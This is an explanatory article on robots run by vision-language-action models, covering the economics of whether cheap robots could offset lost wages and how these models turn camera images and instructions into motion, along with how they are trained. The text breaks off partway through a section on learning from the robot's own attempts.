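# Robots run by vision-language-action models, and whether cheap robots could offset job loss

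## What does it mean to say that cheap robots could make up for lost jobs?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are neural networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. One VLA can control several kinds of robot, from a benchtop arm to a humanoid, and robots have been getting cheaper. Together, these changes have revived an old dispute about whether machines that replace workers leave them worse off. If robots take over much of the physical labour that people are now paid to do, those workers lose their wages. Optimists reply that the same robots could leave them no worse off, because goods would cost less, other jobs would appear, and households could own robots or a share of what robots earn.

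People have worried about robots replacing workers for as long as the word "robot" has existed. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, took the word from *robota*, the forced labour that a serf owed a lord. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) links Čapek's unpaid artificial workers to Unimate, the first industrial robot, a single arm that began pulling hot metal parts from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. By 2025, about 5 million industrial robots were working in factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026).

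### From recorded motions to instructions in words

The economics of those 5 million machines depend mostly on how people set them up. *Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of motion, for automated work in an industrial setting. A manipulator is a series of jointed or sliding segments, usually an arm. A gripper, welding gun or other tool goes on the end. To program the arm, a trained worker switches it to manual mode and steers it through the task with a portable control box called a teach pendant. The controller stores the sequence, and the arm repeats it.

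This works well as long as nothing changes. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that the robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. If an arm is lifting castings off a conveyor and one arrives ten centimetres too far to the left, the gripper misses it unless an engineer has added a sensor and written code for that case. Engineers do add sensors, including cameras, but each variation they plan for takes more of their time. It is usually easier to arrange the factory around the robot, with parts in fixed positions and guards to keep people out of the arm's reach.

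The cost of this arranging kept robots in large factories. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) drew on interviews with robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. It found that the robot itself was a small fraction of the cost of automating a production line. The expensive part was integration, which means designing the work area, programming the robot and connecting it to the other machines. Even a small change to the line could require the integrator to return. A carmaker that repeats one weld for years can spread that cost over many cars, but a workshop that makes forty of one product and then sixty of another has too few units to spread it over.

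Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms with padding, rounded edges and sensors that limit force and speed, so that people can work beside them without a cage. Somebody still had to program them, however. IFR counted almost 55,000 new cobots in 2022, just under a tenth of that year's industrial robots.

Instructing a robot in words could directly reduce the cost of programming it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind demonstration in which a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The instruction contains no coordinates, so the network has to get the positions of the can and the bin from camera images. If someone moves the bin, the same instruction should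 still work. Google DeepMind released a successor in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous and more reliable. If robots can follow such instructions dependably, a task will no longer have to recur a hundred thousand times to be worth giving to a robot, and even one that comes up twice a year in somebody's kitchen might qualify.

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. In a robot run by a VLA, the policy is the trained network. A vision-language model (VLM) is a related network that takes in images and text but produces only text. Given a photograph of a messy kitchen, it can list the steps for clearing up, but it can't carry them out. Google DeepMind's system uses a VLM to break a long job into steps and track progress, and a VLA to turn each step into motor commands. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action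 Models for Robotics*, use the name VLA only for systems that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes networks that only choose from a fixed set of ready-made skills. The distinction matters commercially because somebody has to build each of those skills.

The robot's body, or embodiment, is chosen separately from the policy that controls it. A fixed arm needs the work brought to it, while a wheeled base with one or two arms can travel between places of work. A humanoid has two arms and usually two legs. Its designers reason that homes and workplaces already suit the human body, but it has to keep its balance. The dispute about jobs doesn't depend on whether robots have legs, though popular discussion tends to picture humanoids. Robots with much plainer bodies already work outside factory production. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according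 to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), and the largest group was machines for transport and logistics.

### Two meanings of "self-reliant"

Enthusiasts for cheap robots often promise self-reliance, which can mean either that a robot works without a human helper or that a household provides for itself with machines it owns. The first is what ISO calls autonomy, the ability to perform intended tasks from the robot's own state and sensing "without human intervention", and ISO treats it as a matter of degree. In the second sense, a household's robot does cooking, cleaning and repairs that the family would otherwise pay for.

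A robot's autonomy and a household's self-sufficiency don't necessarily go together. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) described NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X. At the time, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled its every move from another site. This is called teleoperation, and developers also use it to record training examples. ISO's vocabulary classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a "robot". A family with such a machine might dismiss its cleaner and feel more self-sufficient, even though a paid worker elsewhere was still cleaning the house. 1X expected to need its operators much less by 2026. In contrast, a logistics company's warehouse robot that runs all night unattended is autonomous, but it doesn't help any household provide for itself.

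Autonomy matters to the economic argument mainly because it lowers the cost of robot work. If each robot needs its own operator, every hour of robot work requires paying someone for an hour. If one operator can handle ten robots, each hour of robot work requires only six minutes of paid labor.

### What would have to replace the wage

Economists usually sort automation's consequences for workers into three effects, and *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes each. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labour when cheaper production increases output and spending. The new-task effect, also called the reinstatement effect, raises demand for labour when work appears that people do better than machines.

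These effects are about jobs and wages. The claim that cheap robots could make up for lost jobs is wider, because a family's living standard also depends on prices and on what the family owns. In the third quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,232 a week before tax, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). A worker who lost that job to a robot would lose about $64,000 a year, not counting health insurance and other benefits. Four things could make up for that loss: lower prices, new paid work, household production by a robot the family owns, and income from owning robots.

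*If labor becomes nearly free, how will people earn a living?* (2026), by the think tank RethinkX, is a good example of the optimistic view. RethinkX expects the cost of living to fall steeply. It also expects a "grace period" in which people earn well by directing teams of robots or operating them remotely. When that period ends, it argues, people will need an income that does not come from labour, such as a dividend or a stake in the robots.

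If a worker who earned a wage w is left with an income y, the cost of living has to fall by a fraction of at least 1 − y/w for them to keep the same purchasing power. Someone who moves from $1,232 a week to a job at $900 needs prices to fall by 27 per cent, and someone left with half the old wage needs them to halve. Lower prices can't make up for the loss of all income unless everything becomes free.

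People also dispute how low prices can go. If wages make up half the price of a restaurant meal, free labour in the restaurant can at most halve it. RethinkX replies that labour goes into every earlier step too, so the ingredients, the oven and the building would also get cheaper. That seems partly right, but land and ores are scarce for reasons other than the cost of labour. The fair comparison is with what prices would have been without the robots. Consumer prices rose by 3.5 per cent in the year to that same quarter, while median earnings rose by 1.5 per cent, so savings from robots could easily appear as slightly slower inflation, which few people would notice as a gain.

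New paid work is the most familiar replacement. The blog essay *What Would You Do if Labor Was Free?* argues that cheap robots would make it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody does now because labour costs too much, such as maintaining gutters before they leak or repairing shoes that people throw away because a new pair costs less. People would still have to decide what to build and what to fix. A reader's comment on the essay objects that the extra demand might simply be for more robots. For the worker in the example, a new job counts as a full offset only if it matches the old one in purchasing power and also makes up for the time without pay. Six months out of work at the median wage costs about $32,000, which a new job paying 10 per cent more than the old one would take five years to earn back.

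Household production means the goods and services that people make for themselves without pay, such as meals, cleaning and care. *When we have droids* (2026), a personal blog post, suggests that a general-purpose robot might eventually fix a simple leak, paint a wall, do basic wiring and replace some pre-cooked food. A family saves money only when the robot replaces something it used to pay for. If the family paid $25 an hour for outside help, the robot would have to replace about 49 hours of that help every week to match the median wage, and more to cover the cost of the robot, its power and its repairs. A family that always did its own cleaning would gain useful time but save no money, and someone who has just lost a full-time job already has forty extra free hours a week and needs money for rent.

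The remaining way to replace lost wages is through income from ownership. A family might rent out its robot, hold shares in companies that use robots, or receive payments from a public fund that holds such shares. To replace the median wage, a rented robot would have to earn about $175 a day after all costs, every day of the year. A family would need about $1.3 million in shares paying 5 per cent a year to get the same income.

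Several sources together could make up for the lost wage. Suppose the worker finds a job at $800 a week, a household robot saves another $100 a week after its costs, and prices fall by 10 per cent. Matching the old purchasing power now takes $1,109 a week, so the remaining $209 a week, or nearly $11,000 a year, would have to come from ownership. But these sources affect one another. If robots make professional cleaning very cheap, a robot that cleans at home saves its owner very little. If competition between robot owners lowers prices, it also lowers the income from owning a robot.

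### The average person and the person who lost the job

Suppose ten workers each earn $64,000 a year. A robot takes over one worker's job, and the cheaper goods that result are worth $8,000 a year to each of the other nine. The nine gain $72,000 between them and the tenth loses $64,000, so the group is better off by an average of $800 a person, even though one member no longer has a wage. The nine could compensate the tenth in full and still come out ahead, but the average gain doesn't mean that they will.

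The claim that cheap robots could offset job loss can therefore be true of the average person but false of the person who lost the job, and arguments on this subject often switch between the two. Alexander points out that the danger of an economy that no longer needs to pay its people will appear only in the combined accounts of all companies, not in any single company's. The worker in the example has the opposite problem, because the total looks fine and hides the individual loss.

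The four replacements also reach different people. Lower prices help everyone who buys the cheaper goods, but they help people who still have a full income the most. New jobs go to people with the right skills in the right place, who may not be the people the robots replaced. A household robot helps families that can afford one, and income from shares goes to people who already own them, unless a government or an employer arranges otherwise. RethinkX expects the change to take roughly 15 to 20 years, so a worker who loses a job at 55, early in that period, could reach retirement before most of the gains arrive.

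## How does a vision-language-action model turn images and instructions into movement?

To follow an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", a two-armed robot needs a target position for each joint, and many research robots need new targets 50 times a second. A VLA has to produce those numbers from the sentence and a few camera images, quickly enough to keep the arms moving smoothly. The method it uses also affects what robot work costs, because it determines how much computing hardware each robot needs.

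### From camera to motor

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the robot's policy as

π(A_t | o_t)

which means the probability of the movements A_t given the observation o_t at time t. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state, usually its joint positions. A_t is an action chunk, a list of the next H actions. If H is 50 and the robot carries out 50 actions a second, one chunk covers one second. The policy is a probability because there is seldom only one good way to move. A person might pick up the same cup by the handle or by the rim.

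The network first cuts each image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words and the joint positions into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every list using the others, so that the word "cup" becomes linked to the patches that show one. Developers start from a VLM, which has already learned from web images and text to match words with parts of a picture, so they don't need robot data to build this link. They then train the VLM further to output movements. At this stage it mostly has to learn how a particular arm should move, given what the images show.

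*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes images from up to four cameras, with one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. It can also take up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart, which help when the robot has to keep track of which drawer it has already opened. The model outputs a chunk of 50 actions. Each action gives either target angles for the joints or a target position for the gripper. If it gives a gripper position, a standard geometric calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the gripper there. A simple feedback controller then drives each motor, pushing harder the further the joint is from its target and damping the motion so that the joint doesn't overshoot.

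The last step in moving the robot still relies on ordinary control engineering. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends separate low-level controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and controlling force.

### Movements as words

A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary. The first VLAs produced movements in the same way. RT-2, the 2023 Google DeepMind model for which researchers coined the term "vision-language-action model", represented movements as text tokens.

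To do this, developers divide the range of each continuous quantity into bins. If the gripper can move within a 20 cm range, dividing that range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.8 mm wide. The network outputs one bin number for each part of the movement, typically three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper opens. As with text, training raises the probability of the correct output, which here is the bin that matches the demonstration.

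A precision of 0.8 mm is more than enough for handling a cup, but generating actions quickly enough is difficult. At seven tokens per action and 50 actions a second, the network has to generate 350 tokens, one after another, for each second of movement. RT-2's largest version, with 55 billion parameters, managed one to three actions a second. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, manages about six.

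Neighbouring actions in a smooth reach are nearly the same, so FAST can compress them by describing the whole curve with a few numbers. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG images. Kadam and Parsa report that token-based models using FAST match their main rivals and train up to five times faster. Another design, VLA-0, leaves the VLM unchanged and has it write the actions as ordinary digits. This works surprisingly well on a simulated benchmark, but VLA-0 runs at only 4 Hz (four times a second) on a top-end desktop graphics card.

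### Why averaging fails, and how flow matching avoids it

A network could also output joint angles directly as numbers instead of tokens. This method, called regression, is the fastest option, but it goes wrong when the demonstrations show different movements for the same situation.

Suppose a vase stands between the cup and the shelf. Half the demonstrators moved the cup round it to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1), and the network is trained to minimise squared error. If it always predicts +1, the error is 0 for half the demonstrations and 4 for the rest, an average of 2. If it predicts 0, the error is 1 every time. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0, which sends the cup straight into the vase. Absolute error, which some regression models use, only partly solves this because it scores every course between −1 and +1 equally. Kadam and Parsa consider regression well suited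 to narrow fine-tuning, which makes sense if the demonstrations all show one task done in much the same way. Ai and colleagues treat this kind of averaging as a central problem for models that learn from many people and many robots.

Tokens avoid this problem because a network can give the "left" bin and the "right" bin a probability of one half each and then pick one. Flow matching also avoids it, but works with continuous numbers. It starts with random noise and changes it in small steps until it becomes an action. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in the most advanced systems.

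For training, the developers take a demonstrated action a, a random number ε and a value s between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_s = (1 − s)·ε + s·a

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The velocity that carries the noise to the action in one unit of time is a − ε. The network v receives the mixture, the value of s and the observation o, and has to predict that velocity. Its training loss is the average squared error,

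L = E[ ‖v(x_s, s, o) − (a − ε)‖² ]

where E means the average over demonstrations, random draws and values of s. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, use a loss of this form for a model that comes up again below.

Suppose the noise for a single joint is 0.8 and the right action is 0.2. The correct velocity is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. When the robot runs, the network receives 0.8, predicts −0.6, and takes ten steps of length 0.1. Each step lowers the value by 0.06, from 0.8 to 0.74, then 0.68, until it reaches 0.2 after the tenth. A real model does this for every joint and every moment in the chunk at once. π0.7 takes five steps instead of ten.

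This solves the vase problem even though the loss still contains a squared error and the network still learns an average. The network learns the average velocity at each noisy point, and these averages change along the way. If the noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.4 at the start doesn't indicate whether the demonstrator went left or right, so the predicted velocity points to the middle. Halfway through, at s = 0.5, about 83 per cent of the training mixtures with a value of 0.4 came from demonstrations that went right. The average velocity there points right, which moves the value further right, where the proportion is higher still. With a perfectly trained network and small enough steps, any noise above zero ends at +1 and any noise below zero ends at −1. The robot therefore avoids the vase, going left half the time and right half the time.

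Generating each chunk of actions takes several passes through a network. Developers reduce the computation by using a smaller network for these passes, called an action expert, which uses the VLM's internal activations. In π0.7, the action expert has 860 million of the model's roughly 5 billion parameters.

### Moving while the model computes

π0, Physical Intelligence's model from 2024, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, according to Kadam and Parsa, and controls its robots at up to 50 Hz. At that rate a control step lasts 20 milliseconds, so nearly four steps pass while the model computes. If it predicted one action at a time and the robot waited for each, the arm could make fewer than 14 movements a second.

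Chunks avoid this problem and also limit the build-up of errors. When a policy chooses every action separately, a small error can put the arm in a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors can accumulate. Chunks leave fewer separate decisions to go wrong. The drawback is that the robot acts on old images. π0.7 predicts 50 steps but carries out only 15 or 25 before starting a new chunk. With 25 steps and the slowest computing time that Ai and colleagues report, some actions depend on an image more than 0.6 seconds old. If someone nudges the cup during that time, the gripper may miss it.

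When the arm finishes one chunk of movements, the simplest option is to stop and wait for the next, but then the robot pauses between chunks. The arm can instead keep following the old chunk while the model computes the new one, but the two may not fit together. If the old chunk passes the vase on the left and the new one, which started from different noise, passes it on the right, the arm jerks across when it switches.

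Real-time chunking, a method from 2025, makes the new chunk continue the old one. If computing the new chunk takes four time steps, the robot carries out the next four actions of the old chunk in the meantime, so the method copies those actions into the start of the new chunk and holds them fixed. The model fills in the other 46 to follow from them, much as image software fills in the missing part of a photograph. Since the fixed actions go left, the rest will normally go left too. The method works on existing flow-matching models without retraining.

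π0.7 uses a version that moves the extra work into training. The developers simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds at 50 Hz, so the model learned to continue a chunk that was already under way. Its actual computing time is between 38 and 127 milliseconds, depending on how many extra images it takes in.

### One network, two speeds, or a planner with a controller

π0 and OpenVLA are single networks: images and instruction go in at one end and actions come out at the other. This is simple to train, but the whole network has to run for every chunk, and the same network has to work out what the instruction means and how to bend the wrist.

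Some models split that work between a slow part and a fast one. In GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, a vision-language model runs at 10 Hz and passes internal numbers to an action module, which produces movements at 120 Hz. The developers train both parts together. People can't read those numbers as a plan, so they can't use them to tell why a robot is reaching for the wrong cup.

In a planner-plus-controller system, the planner gives the controller something people can inspect, such as a sentence, a path drawn on the camera image or a picture of the goal. For the cup, the planner might output "grasp the cup", then "lift it above the shelf", then "put it down". Developers can train the two models separately and replace either one. Hi Robot, a 2025 system of this kind, accepts spoken-style corrections while it works. But a short sentence leaves out a lot. As Ai and colleagues point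 out, "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family, from July 2026, uses this design. Its planner, a VLM called Gemini Robotics ER 2, is based on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that a developer registers the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, as a tool that the planner can call, much as a chatbot calls a search engine. The planner sends the VLA an instruction, then monitors the video and works out the next step while the robot moves, so that the robot doesn't have to stop. Anything that carries out instructions can serve as the tool, and Google also tested the planner with a human teleoperator in place of the VLA.

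The planner has to recognise when a step is finished, which is difficult. Hansen and Xu report a test in which ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from just started to nearly done. It chose the right band 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. In another test, it located the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for putting a cup on a shelf, but when pouring, it could easily make a small cup overflow. If the planner wrongly classifies a step as complete, it will start the next one too early, however good the controller is.

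凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial of this arrangement with Mercedes-Benz. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the car production line needed them. The planner tracked the overall workflow, and the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

Some developers control robots without a VLA. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, shows a general-purpose Gemini model using a robot arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The model receives a wrist-camera image with a 2 cm grid drawn over it and replies with commands such as "grasp" or "place", plus coordinates. It then checks a new image and sends the next command. By Kawaharazuka and colleagues' strict definition, this isn't a VLA, because people wrote the grasping and placing routines in advance.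 It also takes two to twenty exchanges to do one small task. But it needs no training on that task, and it improves whenever general-purpose models do, so it could be a serious competitor to VLAs for slow, simple work.

The division of labour is more complicated in humanoids because they have to keep their balance. When a standing robot reaches up to put the cup on a high shelf, its centre of mass shifts, and its legs and waist have to compensate at once. In many designs, the VLA therefore sends commands to a separate whole-body controller, which developers have trained in simulation to keep the robot upright. Other designs turn instructions directly into commands for all the joints. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", but that its movements still need to get faster.

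### What goes into π0.7's prompt

Early VLAs received little more than a sentence describing the task. π0.7's prompt also specifies how the robot should do it. For the cup, the prompt might contain the task ("put the cup on the shelf"), the current subtask ("grasp the cup"), a duration of 500 time steps (ten seconds at 50 Hz), a quality score of 5 out of 5 and a mistake label of "false".

A second network with the same basic design, called the high-level policy, normally supplies the subtask, but a person can do so instead. The subtask matters a good deal. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot got only part of the way when told just to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

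The duration and quality labels are needed because the training data includes slow, clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones. The labels let the model learn to tell good attempts from bad ones, which it would otherwise tend to blend, and the prompt can then ask for a good one. When the robot runs, the developers always set the quality to 5 and the mistakes to "false", and they ask for a duration shorter than that of about 85 per cent of the recorded attempts at that task.

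Ai and colleagues also exaggerate the effect of the labels on tasks that need particular dexterity. The network computes its flow-matching velocity with and without the labels, then adds a multiple of the difference to the velocity with labels. If the velocity is −0.6 with the labels and −0.5 without them, the difference is −0.1, and a guidance weight of 1.3 changes the velocity to −0.6 + 1.3 × (−0.1) = −0.73.

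The prompt can include pictures too. An image generator takes the current camera views and the subtask, and produces an image of what each camera should show when the subtask is done. The image might show the gripper closed round the cup's handle at a particular angle, a detail that the sentence leaves out. The generator's training data covers far more of the world than the robot data does, which can help with unfamiliar requests. In the training recordings, robots had moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. π0.7 needed the generated images to do the reverse task well.

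Physical Intelligence calls this generator "lightweight", although it started from a model with 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as π0.7. It takes 1.25 seconds to produce a set of images, and the robot continues with the previous set in the meantime. The robot gets new images when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

### Predicting what the cameras will show

World-action models make this kind of prediction a basic part of the system. A VLA learns π(A_t | o_t). A world-action model learns

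p(O, A_t | o_t)

where O stands for the next few camera frames, or a compressed version of them. It predicts the movement together with what the cameras will show as the robot carries it out. Most current ones start from a model that generates video, where a VLA starts from one that answers questions about images.

LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues built at the company Robbyant, first predicts the next view in compressed form, with the cup slightly higher and closer to the shelf. It then works out which movement leads from the present view to the predicted one, a calculation known as inverse dynamics. Ai and colleagues found that giving π0.7 goal images turns its task into much the same calculation. Training with these images was so much faster that the team included them in only a quarter of the training examples.

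The argument for predicting views is that it teaches a model physics. A VLM's training data includes a lot of text about cups, but its only direct evidence of how they tip, slide and spill comes from robot recordings, which are scarce. Video is plentiful and shows these movements directly. The argument against is that video models are weaker at language and reasoning, and that they run slowly. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, now controls a robot at about 7 Hz, after its developers made it 38 times faster. Before that, a single update would have taken more than five seconds.

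LingBot-VA 2.0 gets round the delay by predicting future views while the robot is still moving. But a model that builds each prediction on its earlier ones can drift away from reality, for example by missing that a cup has slipped. The system therefore corrects every prediction with the latest real camera image. Zhang and colleagues report a peak execution frequency of 225 Hz. They also borrowed part of the VLA approach by adding a VLM planner, running at about 2 Hz, to break long jobs into subtasks. VLAs like π0.7 have moved toward prediction by using generated goal images. Kadam and Parsa expect the strongest systems to need both approaches, and the designs of 2026 seem to support this.

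### Where the computing happens

Few of these models run on a computer inside the robot. The table gives the figures Kadam and Parsa collected, plus those from Ai and colleagues for π0.7. The speeds come from different hardware and measure different things, so they show the rough scale but can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | Parameters | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | 55 billion | 1–3 Hz | Cloud servers |
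| OpenVLA (2024) | 7 billion | about 6 Hz | One desktop graphics card |
| π0 (2024) | 3.3 billion | 73 ms per chunk | One desktop graphics card |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | 2.2 billion | 64 ms per 16-action chunk | One data-centre graphics processor |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | not published | about 250 ms end to end | Cloud servers, with a decoder on the robot |
| SmolVLA (2025) | 0.45 billion | not published | Designed for consumer computers |
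| π0.7 (2026) | about 5 billion | 38–127 ms per chunk | One data-centre graphics processor |

π0.7's image generator needs another kind of budget, since it runs on four H100s, NVIDIA processors made for data centres.

Running the model on a nearby server adds little delay. When π0 runs on a separate computer and reaches a mobile robot over Wi-Fi, producing a chunk of actions takes 86 milliseconds instead of 73. A distant server adds more delay, but developers can split the work between the server and the robot so that the robot keeps moving. The first Gemini Robotics model ran its large network in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot, and still controlled the arm at 50 Hz. AsyncVLA, a navigation system, keeps a large model on a remote workstation and a small one on the robot to adjust its course, and it tolerates delays of up to six seconds. Delays that long would probably be too much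 for an arm carrying a full cup past a vase.

Remote computing can save money because several robots can share a processor. π0.7's controller takes 127 milliseconds to produce each chunk and produces a new one every half second, so it is busy about a quarter of the time. In principle, one processor could serve three robots in turn, as long as their requests didn't overlap and the high-level policy didn't take up too much of the remaining time.

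A remote server is less attractive for a household that hopes to provide for itself, because the robot can't start a new task when the connection fails and somebody else sets the price of the server. Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model runs on the robot itself and needs no connection. It is a smaller VLA, based on the company's Gemma models, and takes in text, images and joint positions like the others. Google DeepMind says it copes less well with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. The company tested it mainly on standing two-armed robots. The larger model controls Apollo 2's five-fingered hands, which can each move in 22 independent ways.

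## Where does the training data come from, and how do robots learn new tasks?

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 15 million hours to read that much.

Robot developers have no such supply. To train a VLA by imitation, they need camera images matched, moment by moment, with the movements a robot made. A web video of somebody folding a shirt shows the hands and the cloth, but it doesn't include joint angles or gripper commands. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence's researchers make this point and explain that the company has to create its own data. Its π0 model learned from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings,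 according to Kadam and Parsa. Five people working full-time could record that much in a year if they took no breaks to rest or tidy up.

### What developers record instead

Most robot data comes from teleoperation. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Robbyant's LingBot-VLA, which learned from about 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine kinds of two-armed robot. (The company's similarly named LingBot-VA is a world-action model, not a VLA.) Operators controlled some robots with virtual-reality equipment and others by moving a matching pair of arms by hand, which the robot copied. Annotators then cut the videos into single actions, and a VLM wrote an instruction for each clip.

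Every hour of recording takes up a robot and an operator, so laboratories pool their recordings. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known collection, combines more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. Kadam and Parsa note that training for academic models commonly starts with this collection, while most companies train mainly on their own data. SmolVLA, a small open model, learned from 23,000 recordings collected by a community of robot users.

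Xiaomi recorded most of its training data without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how people used handheld grippers fitted with cameras to pick things up in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. The company gathered over 100,000 hours of these recordings. That was too much to label by hand, so a VLM described what changed in each short clip, finishing the whole collection in about two weeks. Xiaomi's robot model still had to learn to control real robots and follow commands such as "put the cup on the shelf", so the developers trained it on about 10,000 more hours of recordings, over 7,200 of them from the company's own robots.

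Video filmed from a person's viewpoint needs even less equipment, since the person works with bare hands. NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of it for GR00T N1.7. LingBot-VLA 2.0 combines 10,000 hours of such video with 50,000 hours from robots, according to *From Foundation to Application* (2026). The video shows no robot movements, so some developers train a network to summarise the change from one frame to the next as a short code. A small decoder, trained on robot data, then turns these codes into motor commands.

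Simulation can produce far more examples, because a computer can run many virtual robots at once. GR00T N1 used 780,000 simulated movements, and Qwen-VLA, a model for handling objects and navigating, used 7.2 million. But simulated cloth, liquid and friction don't behave quite like the real things, so a grip that works in simulation may let a real cup slip.

### Does more data make a better robot?

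When Wu and colleagues increased LingBot-VLA's training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, its success rate on real robots kept rising, with no sign of levelling off. Xiaomi's team trained a model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a 20,000-hour dataset, then measured how closely it predicted movements in recordings not used for training. The error fell with each increase in data. With the two smallest sets, the error rose again later in training, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. Making the model four times larger helped less than adding data. The test used only a fifth of the hours Xiaomi eventually collected, so it doesn't show how much the rest helped.

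In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that more data can also do harm. They trained a model on selected parts of Open X-Embodiment, then repeated the training, adding more kinds of data each time. They fine-tuned each model on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task.

| Robot data used before fine-tuning | Success on kitchen tasks |
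|---|---|
| None | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment only | 54.7% |
| Plus real recordings from other robots | 48.8% |
| Plus simulation | 49.6% |
| Plus recordings of joint angles | 50.0% |

They also tested the models on a real arm, with operators who didn't know which version they were running. Every pretrained version clearly beat the one without pretraining, but adding simulated data made the robot worse at tasks such as stacking bowls.

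Limited training may explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues describe 240,000 training steps of 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples, while their full mixture contains about 180 million. If every mixture got the same number of steps, adding data meant less training on the data that had worked best. Wang and colleagues' robots also varied more than Wu and colleagues' two-armed machines, ranging from single arms with grippers to humanoids and five-fingered hands.

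How developers record movements also affects whether one robot's data helps another. Moving ten centimetres along the room's x-axis could mean forward for one arm and sideways for an arm bolted to the adjacent wall, whereas moving ten centimetres in the direction the gripper points means the same for both. When Wang and colleagues described movements relative to the gripper's position at the start of each chunk of actions, pretraining on the full mixture raised success on kitchen tasks from 45.1 to 50.0 per cent. The same pretraining made no difference when they described movements as step-by-step changes in the room's coordinates.

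The variety of tasks in the training data seems to matter more than the number of hours alone. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of π0.7's robot data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at short tasks it had never seen. Removing a random 20% did far less damage. Ten thousand more hours of shirt folding would therefore probably do little to help a robot load a dishwasher.

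### Learning from its own attempts

A robot that only imitates people can at best match their demonstrations, and it copies their hesitations too. It also has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, adds practice to imitation. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

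The team starts with a VLA already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one job, such as folding shirts. The robot then tries the job hundreds of times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong, to show it how to recover.

Next, the team trains a second network, the value function, to judge from the camera images how well an attempt is going. Each time step earns a reward of −1, a successful finish earns 0 and a failure earns a large penalty. For an attempt that is going to succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left. A shirt that needs 1,000 more steps has a value of −1,000. (In practice, the team rescales these values to lie between −1 and 0.)

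The value function makes it possible to score each movement by whether it went better or worse than expected. This score is called the advantage:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

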